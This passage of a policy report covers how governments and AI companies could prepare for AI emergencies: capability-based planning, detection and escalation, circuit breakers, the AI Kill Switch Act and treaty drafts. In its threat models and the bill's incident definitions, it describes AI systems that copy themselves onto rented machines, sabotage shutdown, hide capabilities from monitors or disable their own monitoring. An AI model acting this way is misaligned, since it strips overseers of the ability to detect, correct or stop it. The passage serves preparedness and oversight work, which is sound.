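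NIST has been more open. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society joined its workshop. It also plans a permanent community for people who manage AI incidents, which could hold tabletop exercises where hospitals and independent researchers rehearse with developers. The group that commented on the October guidance was narrower, because NIST had planned it for organisations that develop or evaluate highly capable agents. That allowed for independent evaluators but excluded most potential victims.

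At the December meeting, the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each promised only to "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by that date.

These dates are in an awkward order, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably check. The auditors could help write the standards, but would then be judging their own work. Four weeks is also little time to find a qualified auditor that does not depend on the company for much of its income.

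The auditor's role is the clearest opening for civil society in the accord, but the plan to "hire" an auditor may exclude evaluators that refuse payment, such as METR. The companies could let unpaid evaluators work alongside a commercial auditor, publish their findings and warn officials directly.

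## Choosing what to prepare when the crisis is unknown

The federal measures of autumn 2026 were a response to stray AI agents, but the next AI crisis may be quite different. A government that has prepared only for stray agents could be helpless against an engineered pathogen. However, a single plan for every possible crisis will probably be too vague to use.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms. The UK Cabinet Office acknowledges in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that officials had based their worst-case scenario on influenza. Officials now plan for all five routes of transmission.

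A plan that avoids that mistake can be too vague to use. If the responsible department promises only to act quickly with its partners, the plan would suit a pathogen, a runaway model or a market panic equally well, but an official reading it would not know who could order a cloud company to switch off a customer's machines.

Governments usually decide what to prepare for by ranking threats by likelihood and impact. This works badly for AI because experts' forecasts of when dangerous systems will arrive differ enormously. British officials assess acute risks that could occur within two to five years, and publish a version of the results in the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). They have treated AI mainly as a slower-moving, or chronic, risk, and include it in their *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). When a parliamentary question in February 2026 raised whether the next register would include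 loss of control of AI, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk.

That label affects who prepares, because the UK government assigns a lead department to plan for each risk in its acute assessment. An AI-driven cyberattack would have a lead department because cyberattacks are in that assessment, but a model outside anyone's control might not.

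### From scenarios to capabilities

Defence and emergency planners have an alternative called capability-based planning. They imagine many crises, work out which abilities a government would need in each, and invest first in those that are useful in most of them. Mengesha and colleagues adapted this method to AI in August 2026.

They began with four classes of threat and collected scenarios from published research. To vary the scenarios, they set three either-or questions for each class and looked for a scenario to match each combination of answers.

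| Class of threat | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do few or many people have the capability? | Is the harm tangible or intangible? | Has AI begun improving itself repeatedly? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is that person authorised to use the AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is that person authorised to use the AI this way? | Do few or many people have the capability? |
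| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do few or many people have the capability? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three questions with two possible answers each give eight combinations per class, so the four classes have room for 32 scenarios. The collection has 28 or 29 (the paper gives both figures), so a few combinations are empty. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers preferred the more severe. An older set of US scenarios shows why variety matters. In the 2000s, the US government derived its list of target capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list was weighted towards capabilities for dealing with terrorists.

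Mengesha and colleagues then defined 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing a model or restoring infrastructure. They took the actions from standard procedures for computer incidents and from earlier plans for AI emergencies. The targets cover the AI supply chain and other things a government might have to act on in a crisis.

For each scenario, raters answer yes or no to whether the scenario creates a need for a capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. They rate it at the earliest moment when it is needed, a government acting in good faith would know to use it, and it could reach its target. Timing matters because stopping a system early usually works better and has fewer side effects, but an unprepared government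 may manage it only later.

The last step is to choose a rule that turns the ratings into priorities. A "no-regret" capability helps in whatever crisis occurs, with acceptable side effects. To find these capabilities, the researchers count the scenarios in which each one is needed and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects. Every scenario counts equally, so nobody has to estimate which is most likely. *Planning and Preparedness*, from the American research institute RAND, applies this idea more broadly, to investments that would benefit society whether or not a new risk materialises.

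### A worked example

Suppose a government considers four scenarios. In the first, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. In the second, a small group uses a downloaded model to engineer a pathogen. In the third, AI agents attack the electricity grid. In the fourth, an AI company's executives secretly use its best model to seize control of the state.

The ratings in this table are invented. The first number in each cell is for effectiveness and the second is for side effects. A dagger means nothing could replace the capability, and a dash means the capability is not needed in that scenario.

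| Capability | Escaped model | Pathogen | Grid attack | Power grab | No-regret count | Count without the pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency with a contact list | 2/1 † | 2/1 † | 2/1 † | 2/1 † | 4 | 3 |
| Tracing the model responsible | 2/1 † | 1/1 | 2/1 | 2/1 | 3 | 3 |
| Warning the public | 1/1 | 3/1 † | 2/1 | 2/1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ordering a cloud company to isolate machines | 3/2 † | – | 3/2 | 3/3 | 2 | 2 |
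| Running essential services by hand | 2/1 | – | 3/2 † | – | 2 | 2 |
| Making vaccines quickly | – | 3/1 † | – | – | 1 | 0 |

The cloud order would not help in the pathogen scenario, because the group runs its model on its own computer. It scores 3 for side effects in the power-grab scenario, because whoever controlled the order could use it to cut off opponents.

The contact list ranks first, followed by tracing and public warnings. If the planners drop the pathogen scenario, tracing ties with the contact list, public warnings fall to a tie with the cloud order, and vaccines score zero. A team without a biologist might easily have left that scenario out, and its ranking would have given the government no reason to keep vaccine factories ready.

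The ranking also depends on the rule for counting capabilities. If the government counts only those that score 3 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects, the cloud order comes first, with two qualifying scenarios. The contact list, which came first in the original ranking, has none.

The daggers mark each scenario's binding set, which is Mengesha and colleagues' term for all the capabilities that help in that scenario and have no substitute. The binding sets for the escaped model and the pathogen each contain three capabilities. The set for the grid attack contains the contact list and manual operation, and the set for the power grab contains only the contact list.

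Suppose the government can afford two capabilities. If it follows the ranking and buys the contact list and either tracing or public warnings, it has everything indispensable for only one crisis, the power grab. If it instead buys the contact list and manual operation, which ranks only joint fourth, it also has everything indispensable for the grid attack. Before spending in ranking order, a government should therefore check for which crises it can buy all the indispensable capabilities.

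### Why coordination came first in the pilot

The pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities. Coordination ranked highest under nearly every rule, led by mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries. The exception was the rule that counted only decisive capabilities. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing AI systems already in use.

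Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the order stays this stable in a larger study, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on how much risk to accept. But some of that stability comes from the rules, because four of the five require the same minimum effectiveness and so were always likely to favour similar capabilities. The fifth rule, which sets a higher minimum, changed the order sharply.

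The binding sets ranged from none of the 13 capabilities, in a scenario about a race to build advanced AI, to as many as 12 in some loss-of-control scenarios. Biological scenarios required few. The smallest sets tended to consist of coordination capabilities. The researchers conclude that a government missing one capability from a large set may be as unprepared as if it had none of them. That is probably too strong, because isolating most of an escaped model's copies could still limit the damage.

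Coordination is also cheap. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each class of crisis and check whether they already have working relationships with developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. Containment needs more groundwork. Forms of containment were the only capabilities that existential scenarios required and catastrophic ones did not, so a government would spend money on them to insure against the very worst cases.

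### Britain's missing owner

Britain already has a process that could include this work. In 2026 the UK Cabinet Office led a National Capabilities Assessment, which compared 23 response capabilities with the government's worst-case scenarios. For the first time, a dedicated team was assigned to challenge the results. But Mengesha and colleagues found that no public body was responsible for identifying which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments.

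The UK government's guidance, *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery*, calls for clarity in advance about which department will lead in each kind of emergency. That became harder in July 2026, when the government dismantled its technology ministry. MLex (2026) reported on 10 September that the Cabinet Office had taken charge of overall AI strategy and that the business department kept AI growth, innovation and infrastructure. The government had not yet permanently assigned some of the old ministry's functions but expected to do so by the end of the month.

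The Cabinet Office is now the obvious body to lead this work because it is responsible for both AI strategy and the capabilities assessment. It is also reviewing how it assesses national security risks so that officials can consider several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. This would make it easier to include AI emergencies, although someone still has to write those scenarios.

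### Hearing about a danger in time

Capabilities are of little use if officials learn of a danger too late. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how US officials would detect a threat, pass the warning upwards and respond. It uses three scenarios: AI that speeds up AI research until nobody can control it, a foreign state that steals a powerful model's weights, and a publicly released model whose safeguards people bypass to get help making biological weapons.

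In the first and third scenarios, company researchers are among the first to see the danger. Under the 2024 federal rules, developers had to report the results of safety tests, but not a worrying ability that an engineer happened to notice during training. An official who did hear about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why a model that was good at AI research threatened national security.

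Wasil and colleagues therefore want a government agency to interview staff at the leading three to five developers regularly, perhaps monthly. The interviewers would ask which new abilities were most impressive or worrying, how much AI was accelerating the company's own research, and what its safety plans and culture were like. Nuclear and aviation inspectors already conduct such interviews. Employees could mention doubts without having to become whistleblowers, and officials could compare answers from different companies.

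The government would also do most of the other work. It would place auditors inside companies, staff a hotline with people trained to recognise AI emergencies, and set up a preparedness office to forecast dangerous capabilities, write plans and alert the president. Agencies would agree on their responsibilities and hold regular drills. Developers would have to give the auditors access and protect their model weights.

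Interviews might have revealed some of the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face attack. But interviewers who spoke only to managers could have missed them, because OpenAI's leaders did not have all the information.

By early December 2026 the United States had adopted some of these ideas, usually in a weaker form. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators, though these would not be government inspectors. The October guidance recommended drills and named federal centres that developers could notify. The Super Intelligence Force does some of what the proposed office would do, but Congress has not made it permanent. None of the federal measures announced that autumn included regular interviews. CNAS (2025) had already warned that the AI Action Plan left unclear how agencies would carry it out and under what authority.

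### Deciding that it is an emergency

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. If a model switched off part of its monitoring during a test, one developer might record a software fault while another might alert its chief executive. Experts also disagreed about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs were best. Developers do most of the testing themselves, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

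The report divides the work more evenly than Wasil and colleagues do. Governments and developers would agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Developers would write escalation procedures, train staff to use them, and prepare fast, adaptable containment measures. Governments would track computing resources, protect whistleblowers, consider mandatory reporting, and help secure model weights. Public AI safety institutes would work with developers and outside researchers on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

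Reporting and whistleblower protection have advanced furthest. California enacted SB 53 two months after the report appeared, though legislators had started working on the bill before then. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after severe alerts is the kind of escalation procedure RAND recommended, but it applies only to OpenAI.

A common definition of loss of control has taken longer. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) pointed out that the term had entered SB 53, a US Senate bill, the EU's code of practice and company policies before policymakers shared a practical understanding of it. The federal definition of a control incident, published in October 2026, helps, but it is voluntary and has no common severity scale. The United States has gone backwards on tracking computing resources, because the Biden order that Trump revoked had also required companies to report large computing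 clusters.

### Stopping a system and coping with the shutdown

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) focuses on what happens after officials recognise an emergency. It separates accidental loss of control from adversarial cases, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. An accident might involve many companies' AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow.

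For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs designed to be reset quickly. US stock exchanges already use them to halt trading when prices fall very fast. Against an adversarial system, officials would escalate in steps, each needing more senior approval than the last, and keep every restriction in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

The framework has three classes of response. Class 0 affects no more than a single facility, Class 1 restricts infrastructure such as computing and networks more widely, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure, including power. Officials should use a measure only when the incident threatens roughly as much harm as the measure would cause. For example, if isolating a region's data centres would cost $10 billion, the expected damage from the incident should be about that much.

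Resilience is valuable in two ways. Engineers can keep recovery possible by giving energy systems physical shutoffs that software cannot override. Governments can make a shutdown less harmful by securing supplies of food, medicine and backup power, which may make officials more willing to order one in time. Food reserves would also help in a war or a severe storm, so they are a no-regret measure.

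Developers have the most urgent task, because they are probably the only ones who can stop an adversarial system before it spreads beyond one facility. Gruetzemacher wants each developer to write its own plan for loss-of-control incidents, including internal circuit breakers and procedures for reporting worrying behaviour. Policymakers would strengthen critical infrastructure against attacks by AI systems as well as by people.

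The October guidance includes part of this advice, that developers should be able to stop their agents quickly. For 2026, Britain planned an energy resilience strategy and advice for households on coping with disruption, but these were general preparations, not specific to an AI crisis. There is no public sign that any government has built the national or international circuit breakers that Gruetzemacher describes.

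Gruetzemacher considers resilience easier to achieve politically than a slowdown in AI development. It probably is, but American voters gave presidents no measurable credit for spending on preparedness. The framework also leaves out detection and verification, so officials might not know at first whether they faced an accident or an adversary. Resetting a circuit breaker quickly would be right after an accident but dangerous if the system was hostile. Officials could have the system cut off automatically in both cases and delay the reset until investigators had ruled out an adversary, though this would prolong the interruption.

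### How much to trust the rankings

Capability-based planning relies on ratings of capabilities instead of forecasts, but those ratings are also judgements. In the worked example, if one rater gave tracing a 2 instead of a 1 against the pathogen, tracing would tie with the contact list. Mengesha and colleagues had each capability rated at most twice, and they describe the ratings as informed guesses where no state has ever used the power being rated.

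A larger panel would help, but the number of ratings grows quickly as capabilities and scenarios are added. With 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios there are 1,820 pairs, and five ratings for each would mean up to 9,100 judgements per person. The researchers tried using language models as raters, but say the models' reliability must first be checked against experts' judgements.

The ratings also assume a generally competent government, but real governments differ in what they can do. For example, a country can cut off computing power more easily if the data centres are on its territory. Each government would need to audit its own powers and staff before using the ranking to set a budget.

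Scenario lists go out of date too. Mengesha and colleagues report that the American scenarios of the mid-2000s still shaped the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. They want governments to review scenarios when agreed warning signs appear, but do not specify the signs. Wasil and colleagues' scenarios from 2024 did not include hundreds of agents attacking another company during a test. Their hotline, auditors and drills would still have been relevant to that attack, which is modest evidence that capabilities can stay useful longer than the scenarios behind them.

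No AI crisis has yet tested the method. The FDA's emergency powers during COVID-19 and the broadly worded bank rescue law of 2008 offer some support for it, but it is easy in hindsight to pick out flexible powers that worked.

A fairer test would compare ratings with what later happened. *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations* (Jackson, Faith and Willis, 2010) used after-action reports from real emergencies to measure how response systems had performed. Researchers could ask people unfamiliar with the AI incidents of 2026 to rate capabilities using only the information available beforehand, then check whether lacking the highest-rated ones had caused the delays.

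Exercises could provide weaker evidence sooner. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, participants act as senior US national security officials recommending a response to an AI crisis. Organisers could give some groups a ranked list of capabilities and others an ordinary plan, then compare how many missing powers each group noticed. Even a clear difference would not show whether real officials would shut down a data centre on uncertain evidence, at a cost of billions.

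## Laws and treaties drafted in advance

A government may have worked out which capabilities it needs in an AI crisis and still lack the legal authority to use them. For example, officials may rehearse isolating a data centre and then find, in a real crisis, that no law requires its owner to comply.

A proposal is shelf-ready when legislators or diplomats could adopt it without first settling its main terms. A bill is nearly shelf-ready if it defines the systems it covers, names the official who decides, limits what that official may order and for how long, and provides funding. To be fully ready, it also needs a sponsor and committee staff who have already read it. A report that only recommends letting governments pause dangerous systems is not shelf-ready. Before the 2008 bank rescue, the US Treasury had spent months with a comparison of its options in hand, but it had no bill that resolved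 legislators' questions.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to improve cyber defence, came closer. In March 2020 it published more than 80 recommendations, nine months before the public learned that hackers had entered federal agencies' networks through SolarWinds software. gabsherm writes that Congress drew heavily on the recommendations for its 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, and that the government carried out roughly 80 per cent of them within five years. Serving members of Congress sat on the commission, so its proposals had sponsors from the start. But the 2022 law left the details to a rule that CISA was still finishing in October 2026.

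### Three requirements and a climate treaty

Wilkinson and colleagues set three requirements for off-the-shelf international agreements. Governments must already have settled a fixed core, which covers the main obligations, the wording, implementation and, in general terms, enforcement. The rest should be modular, so that negotiators can choose the parts that suit the crisis and amend them later. Existing bodies should be ready to monitor and enforce the agreement.

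An AI agreement might have a core duty for governments to tell each other within 24 hours about an AI system outside human control, with separate modules for crises involving pathogens and financial markets. The Financial Stability Board could run the financial module, since it already has crisis arrangements that Chatham House suggests extending to AI-driven shocks. Having separate modules partly addresses the objection that drafters may prepare for the wrong crisis. No module would cover a crisis nobody imagined, although the core duty might still apply.

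Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of coolants, to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The amendment meets all three requirements. Every party must cut its HFCs, but richer countries had to start in 2019, most developing countries froze their use in 2024, and India and several other hot countries have until 2028 to do so. The Protocol already had a system for reporting and a fund to help poorer countries. Informal talks alongside the official ones let negotiators try out ideas without committing their governments.

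The Kigali Amendment, which limits the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), is a weaker example of responding to a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues say the ready draft sped up agreement on protecting the ozone layer, but HFCs do little damage to ozone. Governments restricted them because they warm the climate, and no sudden disaster forced the decision. Agreement came seven years after the first proposals in 2009.

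The two conventions that governments agreed on within five months of the Chernobyl accident are a better precedent for acting quickly. One covers notifying other countries of a nuclear accident, and the other covers sending help. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Few governments had shown much interest in making them binding, but after the accident diplomats could start from the guidelines and rely on an existing agency to administer the conventions.

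Chatham House also suggests that governments draft an agreement now and leave hard questions about enforcement, cost and sovereignty until they approve it. That would make it easier to start talking, but the treaty would be unfinished when a crisis came, and negotiators would have to settle the questions most likely to divide them during the crisis.

### Triggers, institutes and back-channels

Chatham House wants each country to have contingency powers that take effect automatically when a defined trigger occurs. Officials could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a company's operations and open channels to other governments. Courts would set limits, and strict transparency rules would guard against misuse.

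Automatic triggers work best when nobody can dispute that the condition has been met. A stock exchange can halt trading when an index falls by a set percentage, but loss of control over an AI model has no equivalent measure, and the developer may hold the only evidence. Under a safer design, officials could automatically get access to the relevant logs when a developer reports an escaped model, but any order to restrict the model would still need a named minister's signature and prompt review by a judge.

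Chatham House proposes giving technical authority to the public AI safety institutes, which already test models and know the companies' staff. It wants governments to give them a formal role in crisis response, with more money and staff close to political leaders. Their international network could also send joint teams to help with an incident, as the World Health Organization does with outbreaks. But much of the institutes' access depends on companies' goodwill, and a company may be less candid with a body that can shut it down. An institute could instead diagnose the problem and leave any shutdown order to another agency.

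Chatham House recommends that governments communicate through back-channels like the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It considers large international meetings too slow for an emergency but useful beforehand, because officials can agree on shared terms there. The American and Chinese governments have announced an AI channel, though neither has said publicly what should trigger a call.

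### Powers that already reach AI companies

Governments already have some precedent for restricting AI models. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were unavailable for several weeks so that Anthropic could comply with export controls, and that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune describes the administration as acting with "few rules or transparency".

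American officials have already withdrawn a leading model from the market under the export control law of 2018, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. The law exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review. A law written for AI emergencies could therefore give companies more protection than they have now, if it replaced this use of export controls instead of adding to it.

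Other American powers are less suited to an AI crisis. The Defense Production Act has let presidents put the government's orders ahead of a company's other customers, which could secure computing power for responders. President Biden also used it to require developers to report safety tests, but it was not written for switching off a model. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president take over or close wire communications during a war or when war threatens. Using that power against a runaway model would be legally untested, and cutting off a network would also cut off the hospitals that depend on it.

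Britain has a broader law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The act doesn't mention AI, but it covers disruption to energy or electronic communications, so a blackout caused by AI would qualify. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers did not use these powers even for COVID-19, and no company has had to practise obeying such regulations.

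In Europe, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model under the AI Act, a power it has had only since August.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) contains the most developed emergency power before Congress. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, so the sponsors had a draft ready before the news created demand for one. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the incident.

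The bill would make large AI companies keep the ability to cut off users, suspend accounts and shut their models down. The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, could order them to do so after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage
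- it hides a capability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

Three of the four require no harm, so the secretary could act much earlier than one would expect from California's reporting duty. The last is so broad that an agent that submitted a visa application nobody had asked for would probably meet it. The main limit is that any order must be "proportionate" to the incident.

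The bill is too narrow in other ways. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only companies that offer the model to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which agents have left once they reach the internet. But the bill doesn't define "structured testing", and a company could argue for days about what the term covers.

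Under the revenue test, a company must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that could exempt a model released in March, because the company would have earned nothing from it the year before. Courts might count all of the company's large models together, and the secretary could change the definition by rule, but it would be better to fix the wording before an emergency.

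The bill also gives no clear authority over a company that only rents out computers, so it would not fill the gap if a model copied itself onto rented machines.

#### How long an order lasts

Neither an order nor the act has an expiry date. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

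The fear that emergency powers outlast emergencies is strongest here. An official who disliked a company's politics could use a minor incident to order a suspension and leave it in place while the court considered the case. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the power was far more likely to be misused or to create unforeseen problems than to stop an attack. He also warned that companies might do only what the government required and stop competing on safety.

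It would help if an order lapsed after a set period, such as 14 days, unless a judge extended it. American experience suggests that the person who benefits from the power should not renew it. National emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

Thierer's doubt about whether a shutdown order would work is harder to answer. Most companies would take fines of up to $20 million a day seriously, but an order cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. An American order could not have switched off the Chinese models involved in one recent case. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that a hacker allegedly used tools built on those models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers.

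### Other bills, model treaties and red lines

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January. By late November it was still in committee. If it doesn't pass in time, he will have to reintroduce it, though by then he will be part of the House Democratic leadership.

The other leading bill, the FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte, covers routine oversight. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan circulated a summary of a different version, which would keep stricter state laws and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed. The two versions differ on whether California's law would survive, which makes a quick vote difficult.

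A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar companies from releasing advanced systems until they take part in a federal testing programme. Axios also lists the AI Guardrails Act, the Secure AI Development Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act.

Drafts of AI laws and treaties go out of date quickly. The Kill Switch Act covers models that took more than $100 million worth of computing to train, and as computing gets cheaper, a model with the same abilities may fall below that threshold. The bill therefore requires the secretary to update the main definitions every year. This keeps the law current, but it also lets an official change whom the law covers without another vote. Advocates could instead revise a draft at the start of each Congress, when they need to find sponsors again anyway.

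Treaty drafts are further from adoption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a full draft in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it at monitored sites. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has instead proposed a treaty in which countries would agree now to stop unsafe training if AI safety institutes judged that loss of control was close.

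The table compares two of these drafts with Chatham House's outline and the British act already in force.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | MIRI treaty | Chatham House outline | Civil Contingencies Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | US House bill, 2026 | Think-tank draft, 2025 | Recommendation, 2026 | British law, 2004 |
| Trigger | The secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred | None; it applies once countries join | Conditions defined in advance | Serious threat to welfare, environment or security |
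| Powers | Restrict, suspend or shut down a model | Ban large training runs and monitor chips | Demand data, restrict operations, alert other countries | Almost anything an act of Parliament could do |
| Duration | No limit | Until AI development can proceed safely | Temporary | 30 days, renewable |
| Safeguards | Proportionality, appeal, report to Congress | Mutual verification | Courts and transparency | Parliamentary vote within 7 days |

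MIRI's draft is a complete text, but it fails Chatham House's first requirement because the governments concerned have not agreed on its core terms. The Chinese government would have to accept inspections it has so far ruled out, and President Trump rejects global regulation of AI. Even a severe crisis might not change both governments' positions at the same time. The draft still has some use because it sets out how a ban could work and gives critics specific proposals to challenge.

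Red lines require less of governments. Chatham House suggests agreeing on which AI risks are unacceptable and linking each to a procedure. For example, evidence that a model was helping to design a biological weapon would start threat reporting between countries. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. To turn a list of forbidden behaviours into a plan that is ready to use, governments would also have to decide who judges whether a developer has crossed a line and what happens immediately afterwards.

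### From a grid failure to a vote

An invented example shows where a law or treaty drafted in advance saves time. On a cold Monday, AI agents that several electricity companies use to balance supply and demand start changing safety settings without instructions. Power fails for 12 million people, 15 die, and the damage reaches $3 billion. The agents all run on one developer's public model.

| Day | No draft | Draft ready | Law already in force |
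|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers restore some power by hand, and nobody knows the cause | The same | The same |
| 3 | The developer traces the fault to its model. Officials ask for a suspension, and its lawyers ask under what authority | The same | The secretary orders the developer to cut off the electricity companies' agents and leave other customers connected |
| 6 | Legislators introduce nine rival bills | Sponsors add a section on electricity to a bill that a committee has already examined | The developer asks a court to narrow the order |
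| 17 | Staff are still arguing over which companies to cover | The House votes | The order lapses unless a judge extends it |
| 30 | Party leaders produce a new 400-page text, and members have one night to read it | The Senate votes after a week's debate on the expiry date | Congress questions the secretary about how she used the power |

On day 3, the draft doesn't help officials stop this failure, because they need a power that legislators have already enacted. It only helps Congress legislate for the next one. Most companies would voluntarily suspend the model after 15 deaths, but a company might hesitate because hospitals use the same model and could sue if it stopped working.

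The dates are optimistic, since the PATRIOT Act and the 1938 drug law both took longer even with drafts ready. A president could also veto the bill. The main benefit of drafting in advance may be a better bill, since members in the second column have time to argue about the expiry date, while those in the first don't know what they are voting for.

If hackers had caused the blackout with a downloaded model, the order in the last column would have done little. The electricity companies would have needed the ability to run the grid by hand, which a kill switch law does not provide. A crisis bill should therefore fund a few measures that help whatever the cause of the crisis.

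### Preparing for the policy window

Some groups are already planning for those weeks. A memo written for an event in early 2026 tells AI policy groups to expect a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important political issue, as the pandemic did. According to the memo, people who expected such a moment had planned little beyond flying to Washington and talking to everyone they knew.

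The memo recommends that each group pick the one to three crises it thinks most likely, write a checklist of specific tasks for each, and update it twice a year. The group should then work backwards from those tasks to what it needs to do now. For example, if the first task is to brief a committee's staff, someone has to get to know them in advance. The memo accepts that the guesses will probably be wrong but argues that an imperfect plan is better than none. It also warns that a group that declares an emergency too soon could damage other groups' credibility, though it predicts that social pressure will make groups act too late.

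Wiblin similarly thinks many people should be drafting excellent laws while they still have time to think, because politicians' willingness to act could become 10 or 100 times greater after a shock. Politicians will also need to explain their response to an angry public in one simple message, and he guesses that informed groups will settle on "ban superintelligence". Drafters would then have to turn that phrase into a definition that a court could apply. A computing limit like MIRI's is one attempt, but it would also cover many ordinary models.

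Planning for a disaster can become an excuse for doing nothing before it. A legislator who has already drafted a crisis bill can tell campaigners that the work is done, and advocates may start to see modest reforms as a distraction from preparing for the crisis. The political climate encourages such delay. In September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called consensus on federal AI regulation that year almost unimaginable. Wiblin responds that some people should work on policy today, both for its own sake and because it builds the experience and relationships that a crisis will require. The grid example supports him, because officials could act on day 3 only in the case where Congress had already voted.

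#### What the companies are planning

Curi reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water, and many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

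The planners assumed that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly after such an event, but would struggle because the economy depends on AI investment and anyone can download many AI models. According to Curi, the planners mainly work on educating members of Congress. The executives know that regulation can't pass now, but they want to shape the laws that follow a catastrophe.

Companies therefore have a good chance of writing their own rules. Legislators in a hurry will need someone to explain how to suspend a model safely, and the companies have the technical staff to do it. They also have money. Axios reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that backs innovation and opposes a patchwork of state rules, has raised more than $125 million from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, the investment firm a16z and others. Critics quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*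 (2026) suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of inviting regulation that would benefit them as the dominant companies.

The companies disagree, which limits what they can achieve together. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes their leaders sending Washington a large number of competing blueprints, some for spreading powerful AI widely and others for containing it. Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reports that by late October, lawmakers and White House officials also saw the current AI leaders as a serious political liability. If one of the companies caused a disaster, their advice might persuade legislators even less, but legislators would still need the technical facts.

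### What civil society could change in a draft

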